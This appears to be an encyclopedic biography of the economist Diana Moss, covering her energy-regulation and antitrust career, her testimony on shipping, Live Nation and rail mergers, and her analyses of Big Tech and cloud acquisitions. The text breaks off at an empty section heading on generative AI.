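# Diana Moss: an antitrust economist's career, from energy regulation to competition in AI

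## Career: from energy economics to antitrust advocacy

Diana Moss is an American economist who works on antitrust, the law that protects competition between firms, and on the regulation of industries such as electricity, airlines and telecommunications. Since 2023 she has directed competition policy at the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a think tank in Washington. From 2015 to 2023 she was president of the American Antitrust Institute (AAI), a nonprofit that argues for stronger enforcement of the antitrust laws, and earlier in her career she analyzed mergers of electric utilities for the federal government. Her career is relevant to the debate over competition in artificial intelligence mainly because she came to cloud computing, and through it to AI, from an industry where a few companies own infrastructure that their rivals need.

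### Training and first jobs

Moss studied political science at the University of New Mexico and earned a master's degree in international studies at the University of Denver, with a thesis on US nuclear energy policy. She received her doctorate from the Colorado School of Mines in 1989. Law360's *Outstanding Women* lists the field as mineral economics, while the International Center for Law & Economics' *Diana L. Moss* lists it as economics. She said in Mines Magazine's *Trust in fair markets* (2020) that she went there for energy economics, and that visits to offshore rigs and mines taught her a lot about infrastructure. Unlike many people who work in antitrust, she has no law degree.

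She then worked as a private consultant on regulation and antitrust. An older biography from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal association that has hosted her at its events, dates this work to between 1989 and 1994; the newer version, *Diana Moss*, gives only "the early 1990s". She next joined the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), probably in 1995, which fits the consulting dates. She gave that year in a 2022 interview with Bryan Lee, *The American Antitrust Institute's Diana Moss explains her view*, but later in the interview placed herself at FERC in the early 1990s.

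### Electricity mergers at FERC

FERC regulates the transmission of electricity across state lines and its wholesale sale to utilities and other companies that resell it. It also oversees interstate natural gas pipelines. States regulate most of what households pay. Section 203 of the Federal Power Act requires a public utility to get the commission's authorization to merge, as FERC (1998) explained when it proposed new merger rules.

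For most of the twentieth century, the electricity industry had little competition for a merger to damage. Economists treated the utility as a natural monopoly because its average cost kept falling as it grew, so one firm could serve the whole market at a lower cost than two. Governments let that firm operate alone and, in return, set its rates. By the 1990s this reasoning no longer held for power plants, where economies of scale had largely run out. Congress had also passed laws in 1978 and 1992 that helped independent generators enter the wholesale market. But the typical utility still owned plants, transmission lines and local wires, and an independent generator had to use those lines to reach a buyer. A utility with market power (the ability to raise prices, or lower quality or innovation, without losing enough customers to make the change unprofitable) could use its lines to keep rival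 generators out. Moss told Lee that this was central to the industry's competition problem.

Electric utilities then began to merge. In *Oral Statement of Diana L. Moss*, Moss (2007) counted about 100 proposed mergers involving electric utilities between 1992 and 2006, roughly two-thirds between electric companies and the rest between electric and gas companies. About 80 fell under FERC's jurisdiction. A merger of two neighboring generators could remove a competitor. A merger that joined power plants to more transmission, or to the pipelines that supplied a rival's plants, gave the new company more incentive and ability to shut out competitors.

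FERC had few people who could judge such questions. Moss recalled in the 2022 interview that when she arrived the staff consisted of regulatory lawyers, rate analysts and engineers, with hardly any economists. She joined the Office of Economic Policy and, according to Mines Magazine, became lead economist on the mergers team. The official biography, the Progressive Policy Institute's *Diana Moss*, credits her with coordinating the agency's merger analysis and with work on "landmark rule makings", which it does not name. Her conversation with Lee narrows the field. She listed the policies under way in her time:

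- the open-access rules, which made utilities carry other companies' power on their lines;
- the orders on regional transmission organizations, which run the lines of many utilities as one system;
- the debates over market-based rates, meaning permission for sellers to charge market prices instead of cost-based ones;
- the commission's merger guidelines.

She said that she was at FERC while this was going on, which is a weaker claim than having drafted any of it.

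The last item on the list is closest to her job. In December 1996, FERC issued *Inquiry Concerning the Commission's Merger Policy Under the Federal Power Act*, a policy statement meant to make its merger decisions more predictable while the industry changed. Under the policy, FERC considered how a merger would affect competition, rates, and regulators' ability to do their work. To assess the effect on competition, it used the framework that the Justice Department (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had published in 1992 for mergers between competitors. A later rule, Order No. 642, added guidelines for vertical mergers, those between companies at different stages of supply, according to FERC's response to requests to reconsider that rule.

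How much this achieved is open to dispute. Hempling (2023) objected that FERC went on to approve more than 70 transactions without defining the "public interest" in terms of the industry's performance. The 1996 statement referred to encouraging wholesale competition, but in Hempling's reading the merger orders rarely mention that aim and require only that a deal do no harm. Moss said in 2022 that some of the mergers could well have cut costs for consumers, but that by her rough count the industry had gone from 150 utilities to fewer than 50.

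### The American Antitrust Institute

Albert Foer, a lawyer who had been an FTC official in the 1970s and then run his family's chain of jewelry stores, incorporated AAI on April 15, 1998. He had discussed the idea with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the law professor Robert Lande. In his memoir of the first five years, *The American Antitrust Institute*, Foer (2003) recalled that when Congress turned against the FTC in the late 1970s, almost no organized group defended it, while well-funded opponents of antitrust were easy to find. He wanted a counterweight at the center and center-left, neither libertarian nor populist. He never got the money for an office, so he ran AAI from his home library, with a network of volunteer experts on email.

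Moss joined the American Antitrust Institute as a fellow from her post at FERC and later became vice president. Most accounts date her arrival to 2001, and Corporate Crime Reporter's *Diana Moss New President of American Antitrust Institute* has her as vice president from 2002. But the same article quotes Foer in 2014 calling her his right hand "for 14 years", and Mines Magazine, which also gives 2001, describes the institute as two years old when she came, so 2000 is possible. A fellowship that overlapped with the FERC job would explain the discrepancy. Her task was to build an energy program, and she soon took on telecommunications, airlines, health care and agriculture as well. FERC invited her back as an outside expert, and the institute reported her speaking at two commission workshops in one month, one on utilities buying independent power plants and the other on market-based rates.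 She also edited *Network Access, Regulation and Antitrust* (2005) and later testified before Congress. The board chose her to succeed Foer after a national search. PYMNTS's *American Antitrust Institute welcomes new president* reported the appointment in November 2014, and she took over in January 2015.

The American Antitrust Institute's *Mission and History* says the organization created the modern progressive antitrust movement, and attributes a general decline in competition to five decades of lax enforcement. While president, Moss described the institute as at the center or left of center.

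AAI's funding is more mixed than its politics might suggest. Foer reported that it raised a little over $1.33 million from 1998 through 2002: about 27% from corporations, 23% from law firms that mostly represent plaintiffs (or from their lobby group), 18% from individuals and private foundations, 15% from law firms that mostly defend companies, and 10% from trade associations. He acknowledged that antitrust fights have rich parties on both sides and that some of them gave money after AAI took a position they liked, but he wrote that money had never changed a position. One early donor, the American Public Power Association, is particularly relevant to Moss's field. It represents community-owned utilities, which had their own reasons to want the big private utilities held in check, and it pledged support at a first lunch with Foer.

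The American Antitrust Institute's present rules are tighter. *AAI Policies on Independence and Transparency* bars any single company or trade association from giving more than 5 to 8 percent of the operating budget in a year, and bars donors from earmarking gifts for a particular brief or paper. The institute can also receive money through the courts. When a class action leaves money that can't practically be distributed to the victims, a judge can award it to an organization whose work helps them indirectly, an arrangement called cy pres. The institute says it has been eligible for such awards in cases from 2001 onward.

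### The Progressive Policy Institute

Moss left AAI in 2023, and AAI chose Randy Stutz to replace her the following February, according to PYMNTS's *American Antitrust Institute Announces New President* (2024). PPI announced her arrival on September 7, 2023, in *Diana Moss to Launch New Competition Policy Center at PPI*. PPI's executive director, Lindsay Lewis, said Moss would bring a "center-left perspective" and pointed to the debate over the consumer welfare standard, the principle that antitrust should judge conduct by its effect on competition and consumers. That principle is the main source of Moss's disagreement with the anti-monopoly school, which wants the law to serve wider political and social ends.

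Will Marshall founded the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) in 1989. PPI's *Will Marshall* describes it as the birthplace of the New Democrats, the centrists around Bill Clinton, with a reputation as Clinton's "idea mill". PPI separated from its sister organization, the Democratic Leadership Council, in 2009. At the time, Marshall told a reporter that he wanted PPI to keep progressives close to the center (remarks reproduced in Chlapecka, *PPI Relaunches*, 2009).

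The Progressive Policy Institute had been much friendlier to the large technology companies than Moss was. In its *PPI Sends Memo to Pro-Growth Democrats* (2021), Marshall urged Democrats to reject a set of House antitrust bills aimed at the biggest platforms, arguing that the bills would hinder American firms in the race with China. A year later Moss, still at AAI, told Lee that those firms had grown dominant by buying other companies while merger enforcers did almost nothing.

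Critics connect PPI's position to its donors. *Working the Refs*, compiled in August 2021 by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog hostile to the big platforms, found 58 groups that Google, Facebook and Amazon had all funded since 2015. Both PPI and AAI were among them, but the two groups took quite different positions on these companies, which makes it harder to explain their positions by funding alone. InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative research group, used tax filings to report that PPI received about $3.1 million in contributions in 2018, five years before Moss's appointment. That total included $100,000 from the cable industry's association and $50,000 from the drug makers' association.

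*Global Competition Review* included Moss in its Women in Antitrust listings in 2016 and 2021. The American Bar Association's antitrust section named her to its "Hall of Fame-inism" in 2021, and *Washingtonian* magazine included her in its list of influential people in 2022 and 2023.

### Regulation and antitrust as "stepsisters"

"Regulation and antitrust are stepsisters," Moss told Mines Magazine. Both are supposed to keep markets competitive, she said, but regulation tries to stop monopolization or collusion before it happens, and antitrust deals with it afterward.

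The government has used both antitrust and ex ante regulation, meaning rules that constrain conduct in advance, to keep electric utilities from blocking rivals' access to transmission lines. Otter Tail, a utility in the upper Midwest, refused to carry power for towns that wanted to set up their own municipal systems. The government sued it for monopolization, and in 1973 the Supreme Court ruled against the company. The antitrust case required proof of what Otter Tail had done, and the resulting order bound only that company. FERC's open-access rule of 1996 was ex ante regulation, and it applied to transmission owners across the country whether or not they had misbehaved. Such a rule requires permanent supervision. Moss recalled a debate at the time over whether FERC could have gone further and made utilities spin off their power plants, which would have removed the motive to block rivals.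 The commission chose to police conduct instead, and she described the resulting system as complex and controversial.

Merger review fits the stepsisters line less well. It is part of antitrust law, but the agencies usually review mergers before the companies combine, so they have to predict harm rather than prove it has occurred.

### How merger review works

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a deal above a certain size must notify both DOJ and the FTC and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing. Smaller deals generally need no filing, which is one reason many purchases of start-ups get no review. The two agencies then decide which of them will examine the deal, a step called clearance, based mostly on which knows the industry better. If the reviewing agency still has concerns near the end of the waiting period, it issues a second request for more documents and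 data, which opens an in-depth review and pauses the waiting period until the companies comply. The agency can then drop the matter, negotiate a remedy, or ask a court to block the merger as illegal. Electricity mergers also need approval from FERC and often from state commissions.

Early in any review the agency asks how concentrated the market is. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms, with shares in percent:

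$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2$$

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index rises when there are fewer firms and, as FERC (2012) noted, when their sizes become more unequal. Two equal firms score 5,000, but a 90–10 split scores 8,200. A merger of firms with shares $a$ and $b$ raises the index by $2ab$, so if the two smallest firms in the four-firm example combine, it rises by 400 to 3,400. Under the 1992 guidelines that FERC borrowed, a market above 1,800 was highly concentrated, and a merger that raised the index there by more than 100 points was presumed to add to market power.

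In her 2007 statement to FERC on AAI's behalf, Moss called concentration "really just a screen", meaning that a high score does not settle whether a merger would harm competition. The 1992 merger guidelines had five steps: define the market, measure concentration, work out how the merger could hurt competition, ask whether new firms would enter, and weigh any savings. She said FERC gave most weight to the first two. It relied on public data and on analyses that the merging companies had commissioned, whereas DOJ and the FTC could compel confidential evidence and did their own economic analysis.

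In merger filings from 1997 to 2004, Moss had found cases where different applicants analyzed the same market and reported very different levels of concentration, sometimes by "several orders of magnitude". That can hardly be literally true of the concentration index, since a monopoly scores only 100 times higher than a market of a hundred equal firms. But much smaller differences would still push a merger past the 1,800 threshold. She argued that new power plants or wider markets could not easily explain the differences, which left the consultants' models and assumptions as the remaining explanation. She proposed that FERC build its own model and check the applicants' work against it.

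The agencies also differed over remedies, though more in the kind they chose than in how often they used them. By Moss's count, the antitrust agencies had imposed remedies in 9 percent of completed utility mergers and FERC had required or accepted them in 6 percent of cases, a difference of only a few deals in a sample of about a hundred mergers. DOJ and the FTC generally preferred structural remedies, such as the sale of power plants, which change what a company owns and need little supervision once completed. FERC leaned toward promises about conduct, such as joining a regional transmission organization or accepting a market monitor, which need enforcement for years. Moss asked FERC to consider structural remedies too, and to work with the states and the antitrust agencies where its own powers fell short.

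## Testimony and filings on particular industries

Moss told FERC in 2007 that promises about conduct were a weak substitute for changing what a company owns. She has since made similar arguments about other industries. Most of them have a specialized regulator, and she often doubts that it protects competition. Her testimony and filings use economics to argue for a position. They are good evidence of how she reasons and which facts she relies on, but they don't test the position, since an advocate isn't expected to present the other side's evidence.

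Her biography at the Progressive Policy Institute mentions testimony before Congress and appearances before regulatory commissions and in federal court, but it doesn't name the occasions. This list is therefore incomplete:

| Date | Body | Subject | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | FERC | Electric utility mergers | Independent modeling and more structural remedies |
| March 17, 2026 | House Judiciary subcommittee on antitrust | Ocean shipping | Consider repealing the antitrust exemption |
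| September 3, 2026 | Federal court in New York, through DOJ | Live Nation-Ticketmaster | Reject the settlement and break up the company |
| November 2026 | Surface Transportation Board | Union Pacific-Norfolk Southern | Called the merger "too big to fix" |

### Electricity and network access

*Network Access, Regulation and Antitrust*, which Moss edited in 2005, takes its title from a problem common to power lines, railroad tracks and telephone wires. Their owners may gain by shutting out rivals that need the network. Suppose a utility earns $5 for carrying a rival's megawatt-hour to a customer, but would earn $20 by selling that customer its own. If blocking the rival wins the sale, the utility earns $15 more.

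A regulator can order equal access and cap the $5 fee, but the utility still prefers the $20 and can look for less visible ways to get it, such as causing delays or withholding information. Moss told Lee that access to customer data was becoming one of these bottlenecks, because utilities had begun to compete with independent suppliers of rooftop solar power. She pointed to a lawsuit in which SolarCity accused an Arizona utility, the Salt River Project, of trying to shut it out of that market.

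In a September 2022 commentary, Moss accused FERC of "deprioritizing" competition. She objected mainly to the right of first refusal, which lets the existing utility claim a new transmission project before an independent developer can bid for it. FERC had removed this right from its rules for many regional lines in 2011, but in 2022 it proposed to restore part of it, on condition that the utility share ownership. The commission reasoned that the 2011 change might have led utilities to put their money into local lines, where nobody could bid against them, and that restoring the right might get more regional lines built.

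Moss argued that the proposal would entrench the utilities' control just as independent transmission companies were trying to enter. DOJ and the FTC also filed comments against it. When asked why FERC was retreating, she suggested that the causes were its engineering and rate-setting culture, its long experience with natural monopolies, and the Biden administration's clean-energy program, which she thought fit poorly with utilities that own both the power plants and the wires, down to the local lines. She didn't address FERC's concern about local lines in the interview. That concern is harder to answer, because a competitive process does little good if utilities can avoid it. FERC's final rule in 2024 dropped most of the proposal but kept a narrower right for utilities that enlarge lines they already need to replace.

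Her other complaint was about natural gas pipelines. A developer can show that the public needs a new pipeline by producing contracts with customers who have agreed to use it. If the customer belongs to the same corporate family as the developer, the contract is weak evidence of real demand. Moss wanted FERC to commit to not relying on such contracts. The commission had instead pulled back its new pipeline policy and reissued it as a proposal, after its chairman faced opposition from Senator Joe Manchin.

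Moss was less enthusiastic about competition for household customers. She called retail choice a failure because people didn't want to shop for electricity, but she conceded the point when Lee objected that Texas had made it work.

### Ocean shipping

Congress left the antitrust laws in force for electricity, alongside FERC's regulation, but created an exemption for ocean shipping. The House hearing in March 2026 was about that exemption. Moss (2026) explained in *Pier Pressure* that the Shipping Act lets competing carriers agree on rates, pool their business and divide up routes if they first submit the agreement to the Federal Maritime Commission for review. Carriers also use the exemption for agreements to share vessels and manage capacity. Outside the exemption, an agreement between rivals to fix prices is illegal no matter how small their market shares are.

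The exemption has limits, and shortly before the hearing the commission canceled parts of an agreement proposed by the World Shipping Council, the carriers' trade association, because they went beyond what the statute allows. Moss didn't think such decisions, or Congress's reforms to the Act, dealt with the underlying problem.

Her case rested largely on market concentration. The four largest carriers had about 30% of the market in 2002 and about 60% by 2026. She added that the 10 to 13 global carriers belonged to three alliances with over 80% of capacity and 90% of trade to and from the United States. In an industry with so few firms, an exemption covers nearly all of them and leaves customers few alternatives.

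Whether shipping is "highly concentrated", as Moss described it, depends heavily on whether one counts carriers or alliances. If four carriers split 60% of the world market equally and eight others split the rest, the HHI is 4 × 15² + 8 × 5² = 1,100, well below the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market, though individual routes could be more concentrated. Three equal alliances with a combined 80% would alone add about 2,100. But members of an alliance mostly share ships and schedules while selling space separately, so treating each alliance as one firm overstates concentration. The alliance data were also old, because 2M, one of the three she named, had ended in early 2025, and its largest member, MSC, now sails mostly on its own.

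Moss then argued that consumers pay for the exemption. She gave transportation costs as 13% of food prices, 16% of lumber and wood prices and 8% of textile prices. These figures cover transportation in general, and her source pairs them with the average length of domestic hauls, so ocean freight probably accounts for much less. She also said that continued protection "guarantees" rates at oligopoly levels, a stronger claim than her evidence supports. In 2006, the European Union ended its exemption for shipping conferences, the groups of carriers that set rates together. Comparing rates before and after would have been a more direct test, but the testimony doesn't do this.

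Moss's best evidence on exemptions comes from airlines. The Department of Transportation had granted antitrust immunity to 13 international alliances, letting their members coordinate fares, schedules and capacity across oceans. She cited economic research, including a 2011 paper by two DOJ economists, to argue that higher fares on routes where the partners used to compete outweigh any benefits elsewhere in their networks. This makes it more plausible that shipping agreements also do net harm, but airlines and container lines differ enough that I'd want direct evidence on shipping.

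The case for the exemption starts with the cost of a scheduled service. A container ship sails on its published date whether or not it is full, so most of the cost is fixed before the carrier books the last container. When demand is weak, each carrier gains by filling empty space at almost any price above the cost of handling the container. Rates can then fall below the full cost of the service until carriers fail or abandon routes, which also hurts the exporters and importers who depend on them. Moss listed preventing destructive price wars and stabilizing supply chains among the reasons Congress might create exemptions. Sharing vessels also lets two carriers with half-empty ships offer the same sailings at a lower cost.

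This argument supports vessel sharing better than rate fixing. The exemption also didn't prevent the Korean carrier Hanjin from going bankrupt in 2016, which left cargo stranded at sea. Congress could plausibly end immunity for agreements on rates and keep it for agreements to share ships. Moss asked lawmakers to consider repealing the Shipping Act exemption and to review the exemptions in other industries. She also urged them to use appropriations and inquiries to monitor how DOJ and the FTC enforce the law.

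### Seeds and farm chemicals

Mergers in agricultural biotechnology raise the question of what happens to research when rivals combine. In the late 2010s, Dow merged with DuPont, and Bayer bought Monsanto. These companies sold seeds, the genetic traits in them, and the chemicals farmers use with them. In *Mergers, innovation, and agricultural biotechnology*, Moss asked whether such mergers were "putting the squeeze on growers and consumers" and placed them in a wider debate about concentration and innovation.

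The usual concern about prices is that a farmer with fewer suppliers has less room to bargain. The concern about innovation is that a merged company has less incentive to develop products that would replace its own. Suppose a new herbicide would cost $100 million to develop and bring in $150 million, of which $80 million would come from customers of a rival's product. An independent company would expect to gain $50 million and develop it. If the company merged with that rival, the $80 million would only replace income the merged company already had. The project would then lose $30 million, and the merged company would drop it. Because the herbicide would never reach the market, this harm to farmers is harder to detect than a price increase.

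Defenders of these mergers reply that the companies' research is often complementary. One company may have a valuable trait, and the other may have seed varieties to put it in or a chemical that works with it. A single owner can develop the package without negotiating licenses and can spread the research cost over more sales. Both effects can occur in the same merger, so the result depends on how far the two research programs overlap. When DOJ allowed Bayer to buy Monsanto in 2018, it tried to preserve competition where the programs overlapped by requiring Bayer to sell businesses worth about $9 billion, including research assets, to BASF. It let the companies combine the rest.

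### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

Live Nation promotes concerts and controls many large venues. In 2010 it merged with Ticketmaster, which sells tickets for venues. DOJ allowed the deal on condition that the company not retaliate against venues that chose another ticket seller. By 2020 six venues had given DOJ sworn accounts of threats of retaliation, and the government extended the conditions for five years. In 2024 DOJ and a group of states sued the company for monopolization.

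DOJ settled with Live Nation in March 2026, a few days into the trial. The following week, Moss told the House subcommittee that a full breakup "now appears out of reach" and that the settlement had effectively shut out the states. But the states continued the case, and in April a jury found that Live Nation had illegally monopolized markets for ticketing and for large outdoor amphitheaters. According to Bloomberg Government's *States Seek Live Nation Breakup after Antitrust Win*, the jury also found that the company had illegally tied the use of its amphitheaters to its concert promotion.

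The DOJ settlement still needed a judge's approval. Under the Tunney Act, the court must decide whether a government antitrust settlement is in the public interest, and outsiders can comment first. In *Comments of the Progressive Policy Institute On the Proposed Final Judgment*, Moss (2026) urged the court to reject the settlement. She alleged that political interference had produced the deal, but most of her filing concerned whether the remedies would work.

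Her economic argument resembles the one about power lines. Venues need Live Nation's concerts, and if a venue picks a rival ticket seller, Live Nation can send its artists elsewhere. It may lose some revenue at that venue, but it protects the ticket fees it collects from all the others. Those fees are worth protecting because Ticketmaster has more than 80% of the market. The settlement keeps the two businesses together, so the incentive remains.

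It relies instead on two sets of rules. The first makes venues' contracts less exclusive. Its terms depend on whether a contract is new or existing, whether an existing one has at least four years left, and whether a new one gives rivals at least 20% of the tickets. Amphitheaters that Live Nation controls have separate rules. The second requires Ticketmaster to let venues sell through competing services, but Ticketmaster would still authenticate those tickets and issue their barcodes. Moss warned that Ticketmaster could slow this process in ways that rivals and courts would struggle to detect. She considered overseeing the whole arrangement a job for a dedicated regulator, not a judge.

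Moss asked the court to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation first, and then to consider splitting Ticketmaster into several smaller companies, because it would still have 80% of the market on its own. Her account of the threats supports the separation fairly directly, but it is a weaker justification for the split. She also doesn't explain in the filing how to divide one ticketing system's software and contracts among the buyers.

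The National Independent Venue Association (2026) also asked for structural remedies, and objected that the settlement's 8,000-seat threshold leaves out festivals and most venues. *Live Nation's DOJ Settlement Is Good Deal for States, Consumers*, an opinion article in Bloomberg Government, supported the settlement, citing an eight-year decree and the end of a long-term agreement with the venue company Oak View Group. It called a breakup unlikely anyway, because the judge had thrown out some of the claims before trial. Live Nation's head of regulatory affairs, Dan Wall, said the verdict could not support a divestiture. In September, Hypebot reported that Judge Arun Subramanian expected to rule on the settlement by the end of October, and that hearings on the states' request for remedies could begin in February 2027.

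### Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern

The $85 billion merger of Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern would create the first railroad to span the United States. The Surface Transportation Board decides whether the merger can go ahead, and its approval would exempt the deal from the antitrust laws. In 2022 Moss called the rail industry a "poster child" for consolidation under a regulator that had not aggressively promoted competition.

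Union Pacific runs mainly in the West and Norfolk Southern in the East, so the merger would remove fewer direct competitors than a merger of two neighbors. The larger concern is that a railroad that now hands freight to whichever eastern partner offers the best service could favor its own tracks after the merger, and a rival that needs those tracks to complete a route could get worse terms. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern (2026) argue that a simpler, more connected network would win freight from trucks. If they are right, the merger could increase competition between rail and road while reducing competition between railroads. Under its rules, the Surface Transportation Board weighs public benefits against harms such as reduced competition, and considers how a merger would enhance competition to offset harms that conditions can't repair.

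PPI announced its filing on November 18, 2026, and called the merger "Too Big to Fix" in the headline. The phrase suggests that Moss thought no set of conditions would be enough, so the remedy would be to reject the merger. The same day, attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia urged the Board to reject the deal, according to Daily Voice's *Senators, AGs Oppose Union Pacific-Norfolk Southern Merger* (2026).

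The Board had accepted a revised application in May but paused the case to get more information. It set a schedule on August 18 and then unanimously refused opponents' requests to dismiss the application without a review, according to Union Pacific (2026). The merger was still under review in late November.

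## Counts of digital mergers, and how AI entered her work

Moss's filings on railroads and concert tickets each concern a single deal or company, but she began her work on the large technology companies by counting how many businesses they had bought and how often the government had objected. In 2019 she mentioned AI as one of several technologies that these companies used, and by 2024 she was counting AI acquisitions separately.

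### The challenge rate

In *The Record of Weak U.S. Merger Enforcement in Big Tech* (2019), Moss found that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had made more than 700 acquisitions since 1987, nearly two-thirds of them by Google and Microsoft. She then asked how often DOJ and the FTC had tried to stop deals like these. The agencies' annual reports to Congress sorted deals by the buyer's industry, so she used industry code 518, which covers internet service providers, search portals and data processing. It is a main code for Google, Amazon and Facebook, but other companies share it, and the five companies also do business under other codes.

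Buyers in this category reported just over 200 deals from 2001 to 2017. The agencies issued second requests for nine and challenged one, Google's purchase of the flight-search software maker ITA Software. They challenged about 3% of the deals assigned to an agency for review, compared with 13% across all sectors. "It's very weak merger enforcement," Moss told CNBC. She presented the same comparison to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2019.

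She has updated the figure three times. She gives percentages without the number of deals reviewed, so the last column works backward from them:

| Published | Years covered | Digital | All sectors | Implied digital challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2001–17 | 3% | 13% | 1 in about 33 |
| 2021 | 2001–19 | 2.5% | 15% | 1 in about 40 |
| 2023 | 2001–21 | 2% | 15% | 1 in about 50 |
| 2024 | 2001–22 | 3.6% | 15% | 2 in about 56 |

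The first update contains too little data to support Moss's conclusion, in *Update on Digital Technology* (2021), that enforcement had "weakened even further". The number of challenges stayed at one, and the rate fell only because the agencies reviewed about seven more deals. Even at the all-sector rate of 15%, seven reviews would produce no challenge about a third of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the overall gap, since 50 reviews at 15% would produce seven or eight challenges on average. In 2021 Moss also raised the all-sector rate for 2001–17 from the 13% she had given earlier to 15%. She didn't explain the revision, which can't reflect a change in enforcement because it covers the same period.

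The increase to 3.6% comes from *In Search of a Competition Policy for the Digital Sector* (Moss 2024). Moss used the same industry code as before and didn't comment on the change. One extra challenge would probably account for it, so the increase is almost no evidence of a trend. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2022* lists six deals assigned for review in code 518, which would bring the total from about 50 to about 56, and two challenges out of 56 is 3.6%. The most likely candidate for the extra challenge is Meta's purchase of Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness apps, which the FTC sued to stop in July 2022. But the FTC issued no second requests to buyers in code 518 that year, so Moss may have classified this case by hand or counted a different one.

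A more serious problem is that the digital and all-sector rates may not measure the same thing. In 2019 Moss described a challenge as a case in federal court. In fiscal 2022 the agencies reported 49 enforcement actions and 291 deals assigned for review, a ratio of 17%. Only 16 of those actions, or 5.5% of the deals, involved litigation or a complaint in court. The others were mostly FTC settlements and deals that the companies abandoned or restructured under pressure. An all-sector average of 15% therefore seems plausible only if it includes those outcomes. Moss's comparison holds if she counted digital deals equally broadly, but if she counted only lawsuits, she overstated the gap, perhaps by a lot. Her 2021 paper refers to forcing "the abandonment or restructuring" of deals, which suggests the broader count, but she never says so outright.

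The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, sent to Congress in June 2026, records 18 enforcement actions and 189 deals assigned for review. It has no industry tables, so it can't be used to extend Moss's series of digital merger counts.

### Digital ecosystems

Moss uses the term "digital ecosystem" for a company that combines a platform, cloud infrastructure and many applications. At Amazon, the platform is the marketplace where shoppers meet outside sellers, the cloud business is Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the applications include video and music. Users of many such platforms provide information about themselves in partial exchange for the service. The company stores and processes that information in its cloud and uses analytics and AI to turn it into advertising and recommendations. The advertising and recommendations keep people on the platform, where they generate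 more data.

Moss argues that these markets are prone to "tipping", in which one provider ends up with nearly all the users. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, and a company can use data on a small group of users to infer what many others prefer. A rival with a slightly better product may still fail because it starts without the users or the data.

This model also explains why she worries about acquisitions that look harmless under conventional merger analysis. A company may buy a business that is neither a rival nor a supplier, but whose data strengthens its position elsewhere. Moss gave the example of Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. European regulators approved it only with conditions, partly because they feared Google would use health and fitness data to strengthen its advertising business.

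In 2022 Moss and David Hummel tested whether digital companies buy more businesses than other companies do. They compared samples of public and private digital companies with non-digital companies in the same markets. As Moss later summarized the results, the non-digital companies were 33–64% less acquisitive and 30–57% less valuable. The number of acquisitions had a moderate positive correlation with a company's size. The results support her claim that digital companies favor acquisitions over growth through their own research and investment. But the correlation doesn't establish that acquisitions made the companies large, because a company with a high share price can also afford more acquisitions.

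### The 2023 cloud study

Cloud computing became important to Moss because these companies had begun buying different types of business. From 2004 to 2009, Amazon's acquisitions were mostly labeled as e-commerce, with some labeled as publishing and entertainment. From 2010 to 2020, the labels shifted toward cloud computing, data analytics, AI and machine learning. Moss counted roughly 150 cloud acquisitions by the five companies since 1998, none of which led to enforcement action. In July 2019, her institute had asked DOJ to scrutinize one of them, Google's purchase of the data analytics company Looker. DOJ reportedly took a closer look that October, but the agencies ended the waiting period early in November.

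Her most detailed work on the subject is a study she filed with the FTC in June 2023, when the agency was seeking comments on cloud providers' business practices. Moss (2023), in *Comments of the American Antitrust Institute*, searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their funding, for deals by the eight largest cloud providers. She sorted the deals by keywords such as "cloud computing", "analytics", "database" and "artificial intelligence". Of about 1,100 acquisitions from 1995 to 2022, about 480 matched the keywords. Cloud acquisitions peaked in 2015 and then fell steadily, which she took as a sign that the main buildout was over.

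The keyword method is reasonable for a first look, but it is quite loose. The most common label, "information technology", covered about 23% of acquisitions and could describe many companies with little connection to the cloud. The count also gives a tiny start-up the same weight as Tableau, which Salesforce bought for almost $17 billion. Weighting the deals by size would require more reliable prices than the study provides. The study lists Google's purchase of Looker at $2.6 million instead of $2.6 billion, an error Moss repeated the following year.

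AI accounted for about 6% of the cloud providers' acquisitions but 19% of their investments, in which they put money into a business without taking it over. Data and analytics made up a larger share of acquisitions than of investments. Moss suggested that cloud providers wanted control of data businesses but were too unsure about AI to buy specialized companies outright. That could be right, but the percentages don't rule out other explanations. Cloud providers might also choose to invest because investments attract less antitrust attention, or because a start-up's founders don't want to sell.

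The study also compares each provider's share of the cloud acquisitions with its share of the market:

| Provider | Share of cloud acquisitions | Market share, 2022 | Market share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 27% | 10% | 100 |
| IBM | 20% | 3% | 9 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 23% | 529 |
| Oracle | 15% | 2% | 4 |
| Salesforce | 9% | 3% | 9 |
| Amazon | 6% | 32% | 1,024 |
| Alibaba | 3% | 4% | 16 |
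| Tencent | 2% | 2% | 4 |

The squared shares add up to an HHI of 1,695, and Amazon and Microsoft contribute more than 90% of it. The calculation omits the 21% of the market outside the top eight. If each of the omitted companies had a share of 2% or less, including them would add at most about 42 points.

Google made more than four times as many cloud acquisitions as Amazon but had less than a third of Amazon's market share. Across the eight companies, the correlation between share of acquisitions and market share was close to zero, at about 0.04. Moss wrote that how much a company bought had little to do with its market share, and that AWS had grown mostly through its own development. She suggested that the heavy buyers were trying to catch up.

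This weakens the argument that lax merger enforcement produced today's cloud market. Stricter enforcement would have done little to stop Amazon and might have held back Google, one of the few companies gaining on Amazon. Acquisitions could still have removed start-ups that would have become competitors, but a count of completed deals can't show whether that happened.

Moss also described the market's structure as stagnant because the top three had kept the same order. But a stable ranking can hide a lot of competition for customers, and by her own figures Microsoft's share grew by about 20% a year from 2018 to 2022 and Google's by 21%, while Amazon's was nearly flat.

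### Generative AI and the merger guidelines

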